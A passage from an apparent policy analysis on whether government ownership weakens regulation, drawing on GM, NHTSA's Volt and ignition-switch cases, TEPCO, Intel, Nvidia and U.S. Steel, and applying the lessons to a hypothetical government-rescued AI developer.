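GM's pension plans created a similar conflict. The Treasury helps enforce the rules on how much companies must pay into their pension funds, and its secretary sits on the board of the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, the federal insurer that pays retirees if a plan fails. In those roles, it should want a company with an underfunded plan to pay in more. As a shareholder about to sell, it might prefer the company to keep the cash. GAO devoted a report to this problem in April 2010 and warned of "multiple federal roles" in the title. That August, GAO drew on all the rescues to advise any government that takes shares in a company to plan for conflicts with its roles as regulator and policymaker.

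Pension contributions are one of the closer parallels in the rescue to a safety condition, because they cost the company money now and protect other people from a loss that may never happen. At the end of 2009, GM's US pension plans held $17.1 billion less than they needed to pay what they owed.

The Treasury does not appear to have been lenient. In December 2010, a month after the share sale, GM voluntarily paid $4 billion in cash into its pension plans, and in January 2011 it added about $2 billion in new shares. The new shares reduced the Treasury's holding from 33.3% to about 32%, so the government bore part of the cost. However, GM's managers made these decisions, and the payments fitted their own aim of reducing the company's debts. We therefore cannot tell from the payments whether the Treasury would have forced an unwilling company to pay.

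The gap narrowed to $12.4 billion at the end of 2010 but was about $14 billion again two years later, according to GAO. GM still expected no required payments for several years, partly because the law let companies count earlier contributions toward later ones. That rule applied to every employer, so government ownership may have made no difference. Retirees had to rely on GM's goodwill for anything beyond the legal minimum.

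AI safety has fewer natural defenders than pensions do. GM's retirees knew they would be affected, a powerful union represented them, and a federal insurer would have faced a large bill if their plans had failed. The possible victims of a dangerous AI model mostly don't know each other and have no connection to the company.

### Why the Treasury accepted a loss

The Treasury sold shares at $33 when it needed $45 to recover its money, so repayment did not always come first. Officials gave several reasons for selling. They wanted to show the market that the government intended to leave. Investors were keen on carmakers, and Ford's shares had risen almost 50% in less than three months. Creditors of the old GM would soon receive shares and might sell them, which could depress the price. GM also expected weaker profits in the fourth quarter. Some of these reasons were about timing the sale well,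 so officials were still trying to get a high price within their plan to leave.

The Treasury became less willing to sell its GM shares when the price fell after the 2010 offering. Krisher reported that the government "balked" at further sales, and it sold no more for two years. By then the rescue was an issue in the 2012 presidential election, and six weeks after the vote the Treasury announced its plan to sell its remaining shares. Officials did not connect the timing to the election, but a sale at $25 a share during the campaign would have given their opponents a loss to publicize.

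The Treasury had also long known that it would probably lose money. In 2009 GAO calculated that GM as a whole would have to be worth $66.9 billion for the government to recover its full investment. The company's highest value had been $57 billion, in 2000. The Treasury also concluded from its own analysis that full recovery was unlikely. In 2012 Massad defended the investment by saying that the auto rescue had saved more than a million jobs, and said that the government should not own private companies indefinitely.

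The Treasury therefore faced only mild pressure to waive its conditions on GM for the sake of repayment. In late 2012 the shares would have had to more than double to reach the break-even price, and no waiver the Treasury could grant would have achieved that. Letting GM buy a jet or pay its executives more might have pleased the managers, but it would hardly have moved the price. With an AI developer, a government could face a choice that the Treasury never did, because one decision about one model could lift the shares from just below the break-even price to just above it.

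The loss is also weaker evidence about the conditions than it first seems. The Treasury gave up some of its return to leave GM sooner, and in December 2012 it gave up conditions for the same reason. A government willing to lose money may still weaken its safety conditions because it is tired of being an owner. In an AI rescue, the terms of the final share sale therefore deserve as much scrutiny as the terms of the rescue, especially if the company is the buyer.

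## Whether ownership softened the car safety regulator

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), not the Treasury, was responsible for regulating the safety of General Motors' cars. NHTSA is part of the Department of Transportation. It crash-tests cars, investigates defects and can press manufacturers to recall vehicles. From July 2009 to December 2013, it regulated GM while the federal government partly owned the company. In January 2012, House Republicans accused NHTSA of going easy on GM over an electric car.

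### A fire three weeks after a crash test

In May 2011 an NHTSA contractor in Wisconsin crashed a Chevrolet Volt, GM's new plug-in hybrid, sideways into a pole to test how well it protected occupants. The Volt earned five stars, and the contractor parked the wreck outside. On June 6 staff found that the Volt and three cars parked nearby had burned over the weekend.

David Strickland, the head of NHTSA, described the following months in his *Statement of the Honorable David L. Strickland* (2012). The local fire marshal first looked into arson. In July NHTSA's consultants concluded that the fire had probably started in the Volt's battery. In August the consultants and GM took the battery apart and found that the crash had pierced its case and let coolant leak. NHTSA and GM each crashed another Volt in September, but neither test damaged the battery. NHTSA's engineers then built a machine to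 puncture battery packs. One pack caught fire on November 24, a week after its test, and NHTSA opened a formal defect investigation the next day.

Strickland testified to Congress about fuel economy in October without mentioning the June fire. The public learned of the fire only on November 11, when Bloomberg News reported it. At the time, the government held over a quarter of GM. On December 6, with the formal investigation still open, Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood declared the Volt safe.

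NHTSA closed the investigation on January 20, 2012. It found "no discernible defect trend" and concluded that the Volt posed no greater fire risk than a gasoline car. By then GM had designed a steel reinforcement for the battery case, which worked in a crash test in December. It offered the reinforcement to existing owners through a "customer satisfaction program". The Daily Herald's *House panel challenges gov't response on Volt* explained that such a program is like a recall but spares the carmaker bad publicity and federal monitoring.

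### The charge and the replies

Republican staff of the House oversight committee made their case in *Government Motors* (2012). According to Bloomberg News' *Volt Delay Shows Unnatural Obama GM Ties Republicans Say*, they asked whether the administration was "too heavily invested in the success of GM to be an effective regulator". They also suggested another motive, since NHTSA was negotiating new fuel-economy standards with carmakers that summer and bad news about electric cars might have upset the talks.

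The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Volt Vehicle Fire* (2012) is the transcript of the hearing a week later. Jim Jordan, the Ohio Republican in the chair, said that President Obama had made himself politically dependent on GM's success. He asked Strickland whether NHTSA would ever have disclosed the fire if a reporter had not found out. Strickland said that it would have, "fairly soon". He insisted that his engineers had needed every day of the delay, and that telling the public a car was faulty before the agency had decided would have been irresponsible and even illegal. He also pointed out that the law forbids NHTSA to count on electric vehicles when it sets fuel-economy standards.

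Dennis Kucinich, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, agreed that the delay seemed long but thought the difficulty of reproducing the fire explained it. He asked Strickland whether GM had wanted the tests kept quiet, and whether anyone above Strickland had. Strickland answered "absolutely not" to both questions. Kucinich also pointed out that the same Republicans had recently attacked the Transportation Department for considering rules they thought too strict. Elijah Cummings, another Democrat, called the hearing an attack on the administration and feared it would hurt GM's workers by reducing sales.

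Dan Akerson, GM's chief executive, thought politics had made the government tougher on the Volt. In testimony quoted in Claims Journal's *GM CEO Says Politics Played Role in Volt Probe* (2012), he suggested that politics helped explain why regulators had opened an investigation at all. Strickland said that NHTSA rarely opens an investigation without accidents on the road, and no Volt had caught fire after a road crash. Officials who expect critics to accuse them of favoring a government-owned company may investigate it more readily than its competitors.

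### What the hearing proved

The hearing produced no evidence that the Treasury had contacted NHTSA about the Volt. Jordan asked Akerson about Timothy Massad, the Treasury official who oversaw the GM investment and signed the waivers later that year. Akerson said they had spoken that week about something else, and that he had only mentioned he was going to testify. He knew of no contact between GM and the White House or LaHood about the fire. Republicans also displayed e-mails from May 2009 in which Treasury officials advised GM on the wording of press releases and on when to warn its union about pension plans. The e-mails show that officials were involved in GM's affairs during the restructuring, but they predate the fire by two years and do not concern car safety.

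Strickland would have known that the president wanted GM to succeed even if nobody had called to tell him, so the Republicans' best evidence is the delay itself. His explanation accounts well for only part of it. In June nobody knew which car had started the fire. By the end of August, NHTSA knew that a crash could damage a Volt's battery and that the battery could burn weeks later. It could then have advised tow-truck drivers and salvage yards to discharge the battery after a crash, without calling the car defective.

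NHTSA may also have kept quiet because it was embarrassed by its own mistake, a motive it would have had whichever company made the car. The agency's contractor had left a damaged, charged battery next to other cars. Strickland admitted that neither the agency nor GM had a proper procedure for such batteries, although Toyota and Honda had been training emergency crews to handle hybrids for about ten years.

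Darrell Issa, the chairman of the full committee, asked how often NHTSA took six months to warn the public when it knew of a catastrophic event. If it usually did so within weeks, the Volt's treatment would look suspicious. Nobody at the hearing supplied the figures, so the record can't show whether the delay was unusual.

The government also had little repayment at stake in the Volt itself. About 8,000 Volts were on the road, while GM and its affiliates built roughly one in eight of the world's vehicles. Fear for GM's reputation might have mattered more, because the Treasury had 500 million shares and a scare that took $1 off the price would have cost it $500 million on paper. But Obama had promised a million electric vehicles by 2015, and he would have wanted the Volt to succeed even if the government had owned no part of GM. The Daily Torch, which opposed the government's ownership of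 GM, reported that Joan Claybrook, who ran NHTSA under President Carter, blamed the silence on "the fragility of Volt sales". She was guessing, and concern about Volt sales could have come from any of these motives.

A rescued AI developer might depend on one model for most of its revenue, so its government owner would have a much stronger financial reason to keep a bad test result quiet. NHTSA had no duty to disclose an unexplained fire, so it could choose when to speak. An AI rescue contract could require the testers to report any serious failure to a legislative committee within 30 days, even if they did not yet know the cause.

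### The comparison with Toyota

Mike Kelly, a Pennsylvania Republican who owned a GM dealership, asked whether NHTSA had treated Toyota the same way as GM. The agency had investigated Toyota over cars that accelerated unexpectedly, and Kelly thought the government had rushed to judgment. His suspicion is reasonable. A government with a large stake in GM gains if buyers leave Toyota, so it would have had a financial reason to be harsh to Toyota and gentle to GM.

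Strickland replied that every investigation is different. Jordan took this as an admission that GM had received special treatment. Strickland then explained that NHTSA follows the same process for every manufacturer but has to adapt the engineering work to the problem. He added that LaHood had also answered questions about Toyota's cars during that investigation.

The two cases are too different to prove favoritism. Toyota's problem had come up in cars that people were driving, whereas the Volt fires had happened only after government tests. A regulator with no financial interest in either company would probably have spoken sooner about Toyota than about the Volt. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in October 2011 that NHTSA had followed its established procedures when it investigated unintended acceleration at Toyota and other manufacturers. That makes it less likely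 that officials bent the rules to hurt a competitor of GM, though it doesn't explain NHTSA's silence about the Volt.

### The ignition switches

A much deadlier defect went unnoticed during the same years. On February 7, 2014, GM told NHTSA it would recall cars whose ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position on the road, stopping the engine and disabling the power steering, power brakes and air bags. GM eventually recalled 8.7 million vehicles in the United States for the defect. By June 2015, its compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths and 229 injuries.

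NHTSA had been missing the defect since long before the rescue, as the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) established, although it looks suspicious that GM gave that notice 60 days after the Treasury sold its last shares.

| Date | What happened | Government's stake in GM |
|---|---|---|
| September 2003 | A driver reports that a Saturn Ion's engine cut out when a knee hit the keys, and NHTSA's contractors file the complaint under headlights | None |
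| June 2005 | The owner of a Chevrolet Cobalt sends NHTSA a letter that correctly blames the switch | None |
| 2007 | Two NHTSA employees review a state trooper's report linking the switch to air bags that failed in a fatal crash, but neither notes the link | None |
| November 2007 | NHTSA considers investigating the air bags, decides not to, and records no reason | None |
| 2008 | The employee monitoring the problem leaves, and nobody takes over | None |
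| 2011 | NHTSA compares 22 models with possible air-bag trouble, and the Cobalt ranks second for injuries and fourth for deaths | Over a quarter |
| February 2014 | GM reports the defect | None |

The auditors blamed poor data, weak supervision and a lack of training. In 2014, one employee spent roughly half his working time screening about 330 complaints a day, and he forwarded only a tenth of them. Some staff who judged air-bag cases had no training in air bags. Officials told the auditors that in 2007 they were unsure when the Cobalt's air bags were supposed to open. GM made the problem harder to find by telling NHTSA that the trooper's case involved none of the components on the agency's list.

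NHTSA was just as slow with companies that the government had not rescued. One carmaker failed to report about 1,700 death and injury claims. In late 2011 or early 2012, NHTSA's staff asked it about inconsistent figures, but the agency took no action until the company confessed in October 2014. A large maker of recreational vehicles failed to file the required reports for over ten years. NHTSA discovered this in November 2004 but did not open an investigation until September 2014. Clarence Ditlow, a car safety campaigner, complained that, across the whole industry, the agency lacked the will to insist on a full recall when a manufacturer resisted (*Statement of CAS Executive Director Clarence Ditlow*).

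Government ownership therefore did not cause the failure, though it could have prolonged the problem. NHTSA missed more chances to investigate after 2008, and the auditors did not check whether GM had told the agency everything. But the government's purchase of GM shares did not visibly change how NHTSA behaved, since the agency overlooked the same kind of evidence before and after.

Owning GM did not help the government find the defect either. The Treasury chose most of the company's directors, yet the faulty cars stayed on the road throughout the years it held shares. The Treasury's hands-off ownership gave it no role in looking for defects, although Nader and Weissman had hoped a government owner would demand safer cars. Anyone judging whether a government went easy on its own AI company will need to know how good the government's inspectors were before it took ownership. If they were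 already overworked and badly trained, a dangerous model could pass inspection without any favoritism.

### Do public plants get away with more?

Two episodes at one carmaker are too few to show whether regulators are gentler with government property. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) uses a much larger sample, drawn from facilities regulated under two American environmental laws. Its Clean Air Act data cover 3,102 power plants, 11% of them government-owned, and 1,009 hospitals, 18% of them government-owned, from 2000 to 2011. Its Safe Drinking Water Act data cover 4,277 water utilities, 89% of them government-owned, from 2010 to 2013.

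They compared public and private facilities of the same kind, allowing for differences such as size, past violations, the state and local incomes.

| What they measured | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking clean air rules | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious clean air violations | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Drinking water violations that affect health | 14% more | Yes |
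| Failures to test water or report the results | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction after a clean air violation | About 1% less likely | No |
| A fine after a clean air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a drinking water violation | 3% less likely | No |

The differences in compliance are consistent but small. Just over 11% of the power plants and hospitals broke the clean air rules in an average year, so "9% more likely" means about one extra violator for every hundred public facilities. When Konisky and Teodoro included every kind of large air polluter, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

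The evidence of lenient enforcement is weaker, because only the result for fines is statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro argue that the drinking water result still counts because their data cover nearly every large utility in the country. Even so, chance differences between cases could easily produce a gap that small. Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded in an earlier study of water utilities that ownership made little difference to compliance. Konisky and Teodoro reply that the study's detailed results are broadly consistent with theirs after allowing for the different methods.

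Their explanation for the pattern is political. A private company can often pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, but the manager of a public hospital has to persuade politicians to pay for it. Regulators gain little by fining a public body, because taxpayers bear the cost, and they can't credibly threaten to close a city's only water supply. A public body also has allies who can get a decision reversed. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, lost a series of regulatory and court disputes over its Tellico Dam. Congress then exempted the dam from the laws that were blocking it.

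That exemption suggests that writing an AI safety condition into law may not be enough to protect it. A statute stopped the Treasury from waiving GM's pay limits, but a legislature that wants its money back can change such a statute.

### Owning a plant and owning shares

A city that owns a power plant employs the plant's managers and sets its budget, whereas the Treasury left GM's business decisions to managers who had to compete with Ford and Toyota and answer to other shareholders. The finding that public facilities break more rules is therefore weak evidence about a rescued company under hands-off ownership. It would be more relevant if the company ran out of cash, because its managers would then have to ask politicians for money, as a public hospital's managers do.

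Regulators also have more reason to fine a partly owned company than a public hospital, because private shareholders bear part of the cost.

Another difference is that the government deciding on the penalty usually had no money in the plant, which makes the study weak evidence about repayment in particular. Local governments owned 87% of the public power plants and 95% of the public water utilities, while federal and state agencies enforced the rules. In those cases, leniency must have had other causes, and Konisky and Teodoro suggest sympathy between public officials, dependence on an essential service, and fear of losing an appeal.

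Dependence, which Alfred Kahn also warned about, is the cause most likely to affect an AI rescue. A government would probably save a developer only if it thought the country needed the developer's models, perhaps because its hospitals and armed forces used them. Selling the shares would not end that dependence, so the sale might not make the regulators much stricter.

In 1977, the political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal concluded, "Large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible" (quoted in Konisky and Teodoro). They thought that people who wanted more regulation might have to leave the daily management of companies in private hands. Their view favors the Treasury's hands-off approach at GM over Senator Sanders's plan to give the government half the seats on AI companies' boards. The more decisions a government makes inside a company, the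 more often its safety agency has to overrule other officials instead of private managers.

A closer test than power plants would compare the carmakers themselves. Researchers could measure how long NHTSA took to act on similar complaints about GM, Chrysler and Ford before 2009, while the government owned shares in GM and Chrysler, and after it sold them. If the agency became slower with GM and Chrysler but not with Ford, and then sped up again after the sales, the critics would have a much stronger case than they had with the Volt. The researchers would have to allow for the public attention that the rescue attracted, which may have pushed NHTSA to act faster.

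## What governments with a financial interest did elsewhere

Japan's nuclear regulator had to make a decision of the kind NHTSA never faced with GM, whether to stop a company from selling its most profitable product. The company was Tokyo Electric Power, which the state controlled and needed money from. More recently, the US government has faced smaller conflicts between money and its own rules at the chipmakers Intel and Nvidia. It has also enforced a costly condition at U.S. Steel without owning a financial claim on the company. In each case it helps to ask what the government stood to gain, what the condition cost the firm, who could waive it, and what happened.

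### The reactors that Japan's government could not switch on

Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO) ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where three reactors melted down after the tsunami of March 2011. It could not afford the compensation it owed. In 2012 a state-backed fund put ¥1 trillion into the company and took just over half of the voting rights. The government expects TEPCO to repay compensation costs out of its profits over several decades, and it planned to cover part of the cleanup by eventually selling its shares at a gain. The government therefore wants high profits and a high share price.

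The quickest way to raise those profits was to restart Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a plant with seven reactors on the opposite coast. The tsunami had not damaged it, but all seven reactors had stopped by March 2012. The U.S. Energy Information Administration expects unit 6 to generate 9,500 gigawatt-hours a year. If each kilowatt-hour saved TEPCO ¥10 in fuel and purchased electricity (an invented but plausible figure), unit 6 would save the company about ¥95 billion a year.

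TEPCO asked the Nuclear Regulation Authority to approve its plans for units 6 and 7 in September 2013, and both units passed the regulator's safety screening in 2017, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In 2021, the regulator banned TEPCO from operating the plant because its protection against terrorists was inadequate. An employee had entered the control room with a colleague's identity card, and equipment for detecting intruders had been out of order. TEPCO took two years to finish the improvements, according to a blog post, *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Power Plant Resumes Commercial Operation* (2026). The regulator lifted the ban in December 2023, after about 32 months.

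On the assumption above, 32 months without unit 6 would have cost TEPCO about ¥250 billion. That is an upper limit, because the company did not yet have local consent and probably could not have started the reactor in 2021.

Local politicians then kept the plant closed for two more years. By convention, Japanese utilities seek the prefecture's consent before restarting a reactor, although the law does not require it. The national government wanted the restart, and in March 2024 its industry minister asked Niigata's governor, Hideyo Hanazumi, for his consent. Hanazumi agreed only in November 2025, and the prefectural assembly backed his decision in December, according to World Nuclear News' *Tepco restarts Kashiwazaki-Kariwa reactor*. He had reason to hesitate, since about 60% of Niigata's residents opposed the restart and 37% supported it in a September 2025 survey, Nuclear Engineering International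 reported. Residents would live with the consequences of an accident, while most of the plant's electricity would go to the Tokyo region.

TEPCO started unit 6 on January 21, 2026, but soon had to stop it when an alarm sounded during the removal of a control rod. Commercial operation began on April 16 (Dalton 2026, *Japan’s Kashiwazaki Kariwa-6 Resumes Commercial Operation After More Than 14 Years Offline*). Technical problems had forced two postponements, delaying it by about 50 days, according to Adnkronos' *(Update) Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Plant Restarts Commercial Operations after 14 Yrs*.

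### What TEPCO had to finish, and what it could finish later

TEPCO restarted unit 6 before completing further anti-terrorism measures there. It has until September 2029 to finish them, so it may earn money from the reactor for more than three years before they are ready. An AI rescue contract could contain a similar grace period, which would reduce the cost of a delay but leave the public less protected in the meantime.

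Such a deadline can still stop a reactor, as it did at Unit 7. TEPCO loaded fuel into the reactor in April 2024 but could not start it before finishing the outstanding safety work, even though the company was short of profit and its owner needed the money. TEPCO has since postponed the restart until 2029 or 2030.

Of the four cases, this is the best evidence that a safety condition can hold when the government wants to be repaid. The government held more than half of the votes, the delay was long and expensive, and the safeguard protected people who had no claim on the company. But the government could not waive the ban. Before the accident, the nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In 2012, Japan replaced the agency with an independent commission, whose members do not have to explain a loss on TEPCO's shares. The ministry still lobbied the governor,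 but it had to wait for a decision.

There is no sign that the regulator favored TEPCO, either. By the time unit 6 restarted, Japan had 14 other operating reactors, none belonging to TEPCO. This makes special leniency hard to believe, though it doesn't prove that the regulator was stricter with the state's company, because the reactors' designs and sites differed.

The Fukushima accident may explain much of this firmness. The regulator existed because its predecessor had failed, and its staff were deciding whether the company that ran Fukushima could run another large nuclear plant. A government that rescues an AI developer might create its safety agency before any comparable accident, so its officials would have to defend a long delay to people who had never seen one.

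A delay also hurts a power company less than it would hurt an AI firm. During the ban, Japan's government had to give up several years of extra profit from TEPCO, but the company could burn gas or buy electricity from others and keep most of its customers. The reactor's electricity was as useful in 2026 as it would have been in 2021, whereas a leading AI model can lose its advantage within months.

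### Intel's grant conditions

Japan's government took its shares in TEPCO before the regulator imposed the ban. The US government dropped conditions on Intel, which Intel's filings identify, in the same transaction that made it a shareholder.

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of August 22 describes an agreement in which the government would pay $8.87 billion and Intel would issue it up to 433.3 million shares, about 10% of the company. Intel would receive $5.7 billion quickly, instead of waiting to meet the targets in its original grant agreement. The other $3.2 billion would come gradually under Secure Enclave, a program for making chips for the military, and 158.7 million of the shares would stay in escrow until Intel received that money.

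Five days later, the Commerce Department and Intel amended their November 2024 grant agreement. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of August 27 lists the changes.

| Condition on the grants | After August 27, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Meet project milestones before receiving money | Dropped |
| Give the government part of each project's cash flow above a set level | Dropped |
| Follow workforce policies | Dropped, except where the law requires them |
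| Most other restrictions in the agreement | Dropped |
| Don't spend the grants on dividends or share buybacks | Kept |
| Don't sell control of the company to prohibited foreign buyers | Kept |
| Limit new chip factories in certain countries | Kept |
| Limit joint research and licensing with certain foreign entities | Kept |
| Don't spend the grants on factories outside the United States | Kept |

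The filing supports Senator Warren's reading of what happened to buybacks, since the remaining restrictions do not include Intel's wider promise not to buy back shares.

Congress had written the surviving restrictions into the CHIPS Act. The Commerce Department could drop terms it had negotiated itself but could not release Intel from the statute. At GM, too, Congress's pay limits outlasted conditions that the Treasury could waive. If Intel breaks the remaining restrictions, the government may be able to demand some or all of the grants back.

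It is unclear how much the dropped conditions were costing Intel. The agreement to share cash flow would have cost nothing unless the projects did very well. The milestones delayed Intel's money. If the $5.7 billion would otherwise have arrived two years later on average, and Intel could borrow at 5%, getting it early was worth about $570 million. The milestones also let the government withhold money if Intel failed to build what it had promised. Intel certified that it had already spent at least $7.865 billion on the projects, about as much as the original award, and then received the cash without having to reach the remaining targets.

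### Did the shares cause the waiver?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the deal as a better return on money the government had already committed. "We should get an equity stake for our money," he told CNBC in remarks quoted by Fortune (2025). This was a financial motive for taking the shares, but he did not say that the government dropped the conditions to make them more valuable.

Court documents suggest that the waiver was part of what Intel received in return. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Intel's board minutes describe the proposed economic terms as unattractive "in their current form", understandably, since Intel had already won the grants and was now being asked to give up shares for them. The directors approved the deal two days later. Richard Paisner, a shareholder who is suing the board and the Commerce Department, says the directors gave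 in to extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. A judge will hear the case on December 10.

The government held no Intel shares when it negotiated the waiver, so neither account makes the waiver look like an attempt to rescue a losing investment. The government wanted shares, Intel wanted money without conditions, and the government could waive the grant conditions without asking Congress for more money. A government rescuing an AI developer could make the same bargain, accepting weaker safety conditions in return for a larger stake.

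The administration could point to the later rise in Intel's shares as a success. After Nvidia invested $5 billion in Intel, President Trump posted an image of himself looking at a chart of the share price, CTech reported. The shares reached a record of $140.94 on June 22, 2026, nearly seven times the average $20.47 the government had paid. On July 2 Trump said of the investment, "I think we made 60 or $70 billion in eight months."

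By November 6 Intel's share price had fallen to $56.28. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning for Anyone*, calculated that the government's holding, including the shares that went into escrow, was worth about $61 billion at the peak and about $24 billion after the fall. The 274.6 million shares the government received immediately, for which it had paid $5.7 billion, were worth $38.7 billion at the peak and $15.5 billion in November.

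These swings are weak evidence of the waiver's effect, since removing a workforce rule could hardly explain movements that large. Chip stocks in general rose on hopes about AI and then fell. Intel's price dropped almost 30% in one day even though its profit had beaten forecasts, according to TechSpot's *Intel stock plunges nearly 30%, its worst day in 52 years* (2026).

The government also has little financial reason to panic. Even after the fall, the shares stood at 2.75 times its break-even price. It could not sell them during the first year, and it may now sell them only through offerings that banks distribute widely. But officials who have publicly celebrated a $60 billion gain might find a drop in that gain to $24 billion embarrassing.

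### A penalty that makes the government money

The government's financial interest also strengthens one condition of the Intel deal, which is that Intel must keep at least 51% of its foundry business, the part that makes chips for other companies. The government has a five-year warrant to buy up to 240.5 million more Intel shares at $20 each, but can use it only if Intel's stake in that business falls below 51%.

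At the November price of $56.28, the government would gain about $8.7 billion by exercising the whole warrant, before allowing for the fall in price that so many new shares would cause. Intel's other shareholders would bear most of that cost. The managers therefore have a strong reason not to try to sell the foundry, and the government has no financial reason to overlook a sale.

A government rescuing an AI firm could tie a similar warrant to safety. If the firm released a model without the required review, the government could buy many shares at a low fixed price, which would not bankrupt the company. The warrant would lose its effect if an accident pushed the share price below that fixed price. It could also tempt the government to accuse the firm of a breach to get the shares, so someone outside the government should decide whether a breach has occurred.

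The warrant protects American chipmaking, not safety, and it is untested because Intel has not sold control of the foundry. Still, it is evidence that a financial interest does not always weaken conditions. The effect depends on whether the government makes money when the firm meets the conditions or when it breaks them.

### A quarter of Nvidia's China sales

The US government owned no stock in Nvidia when it began to ask for a share of the company's revenue. Since 2022, before any financial arrangement existed, it had limited exports of advanced AI chips to China, mainly to slow China's military and technological progress.

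In April 2025 the Trump administration tightened the limits by requiring a special license for Nvidia's H20, a chip the company had designed to satisfy the earlier rules. Sales to China effectively stopped, according to a Caixin Global timeline (2026). Nvidia reported a charge of $4.5 billion that quarter for H20 chips and supplies it could no longer use. In August, during trade talks with China, the administration offered licenses in exchange for 15% of the revenue. Fortune (2025) called this a commission, which Nvidia's rival AMD also had to pay.

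On December 8 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a more capable chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue, a larger share than it had required for the less powerful chip. On January 13, 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses for the H200 and similar chips and began judging each application separately.

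The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) repeated the official reason for the shipments, which was that the president was allowing them "to strengthen national security". The bureau kept several conditions on applicants, including security requirements. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, observed that the H200 was not the best American chip but was significantly better than what China could get at home. That makes the official reason harder to accept, though an administration could sincerely believe that China was safer as a customer of American companies than as a competitor.

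The export control law forbids the government to charge fees for license applications, so collecting the money required an unusual legal route. The day after the bureau changed its rule, Trump imposed a 25% import tariff on the same chips. Most Nvidia chips are made abroad, so ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* suggested that the tariff might let the government collect its share without breaking the law. Covington (2026) explained that the chips have to enter the United States for laboratory tests before they go to China, and that the tariff applies when they arrive.

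This gives the government a financial reason to keep the tests, since without them it would have no occasion to levy the tax. The government also has a financial reason to approve the buyer once the tests are over.

A share of revenue can give a government a much stronger incentive to loosen rules than owning part of the company. Suppose, with invented figures, that loosening the rules lets Nvidia sell $10 billion more chips, and that half of this would be profit before the government took its share. With 25% of the revenue, the government would receive $2.5 billion, compared with nothing if it kept the ban. A 10% shareholder would have a claim on only $500 million of the profit, so the revenue share would be worth as much to the government as owning half of the business in those chips.

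Of the four cases, Nvidia's most directly connects money to a weaker restriction, because the administration announced both together. But the administration may not have weakened the restriction for the money. Nvidia wanted to recover its Chinese sales, trade negotiators wanted something to offer Beijing, and the 25% may have helped the president defend a decision he had made for other reasons.

Events over the next few weeks also count against a purely financial explanation. Çıtak (2026) reported that H200 sales were still stalled in early February 2026 while both governments reviewed them. If American officials had cared only about revenue, they would have had no reason to add to the delay.

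### U.S. Steel and a share that pays nothing

The government has an even more unusual claim on U.S. Steel through a golden share, a single share that lets its holder veto certain decisions. U.S. Steel issued the share as part of the agreement for its purchase by the Japanese company Nippon Steel, completed in June 2025. President Biden had blocked the purchase on security grounds, but President Trump reopened the review.

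This share carries no right to dividends, and the government cannot transfer it, according to Friedman, McAllister and colleagues (2025), in *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*. Its holder can appoint one independent director and block moves such as transferring jobs abroad, reducing Nippon's promised $11 billion investment or closing certain plants. The government put no public money into the purchase, and because it cannot sell the share, it has no reason to wait for a higher price. If a veto made U.S. Steel less profitable, the government would lose no money on the share, although it might collect less tax.

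The U.S. government threatened to use its veto within three months. U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at its Granite City plant in Illinois, which employed about 800 people. It intended to keep paying them, which Lutnick called "nonsense" (Fortune, 2025). He told the company that Trump would use the golden share, and it dropped the plan within days. The White House confirmed the intervention, according to Associated Press' *Trump Blocks US Steel Plan to Stop Processing at Plant*.

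Neither the company nor the government has published the cost of keeping the plant running. It was presumably less than the full wage bill, since U.S. Steel had intended to pay the 800 workers anyway. But the managers had thought it cheaper to stop processing steel and keep paying them, which suggests that the plant was losing money.

The Granite City veto shows that a government can control a company without any interest in repayment. It is much weaker evidence that such a government will use that control when doing so is unpopular. Keeping a steel plant open pleases workers, their union and local voters, who all know the government is responsible, while a hold on an AI model's release would have few such supporters. Nippon had also promised to keep Granite City open until 2027, CBT News reported, so the president was enforcing a recent and well-known pledge.

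The veto also depends on one person. The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government 'Golden Share'* found that the charter requires the written consent of Trump or his representative for as long as he is president. Federal agencies take over after he leaves office. In a document for the Federal Register, Trump named William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, to use these powers for him. If Trump changed his mind about Granite City, he could let the plant close without asking a regulator or a court.

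*White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, in the Harvard Law Review, considers this flexibility an advantage. Agreements of this kind usually contain fixed prohibitions, whereas a golden share lets the company argue its case each time and lets the government respond to new circumstances. That would be useful for dangers that nobody foresaw when a rescued AI firm signed its contract, but it would also give the firm a chance to persuade officials before every release. Unlike a fixed rule such as a required test, which applies unless somebody acts to remove it, a veto has no effect until somebody uses it.

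A government rescuing an AI firm could not simply copy the U.S. Steel arrangement, because it would have to put money into the firm and would presumably want it back. It could lend the money and take a golden share for safety decisions, but as a lender to a firm close to bankruptcy, it would still have reason to want an early launch.

### What the conditions that held had in common

The four cases look like this side by side.

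| Company | What the government stood to gain by giving way | What the condition cost the firm | Who could waive it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEPCO | Profits to cover compensation, and a higher price for its shares | Up to about ¥250bn for one reactor, using the assumption above | An independent regulator, while the governor could also delay a restart | The ban held until TEPCO had improved its security |
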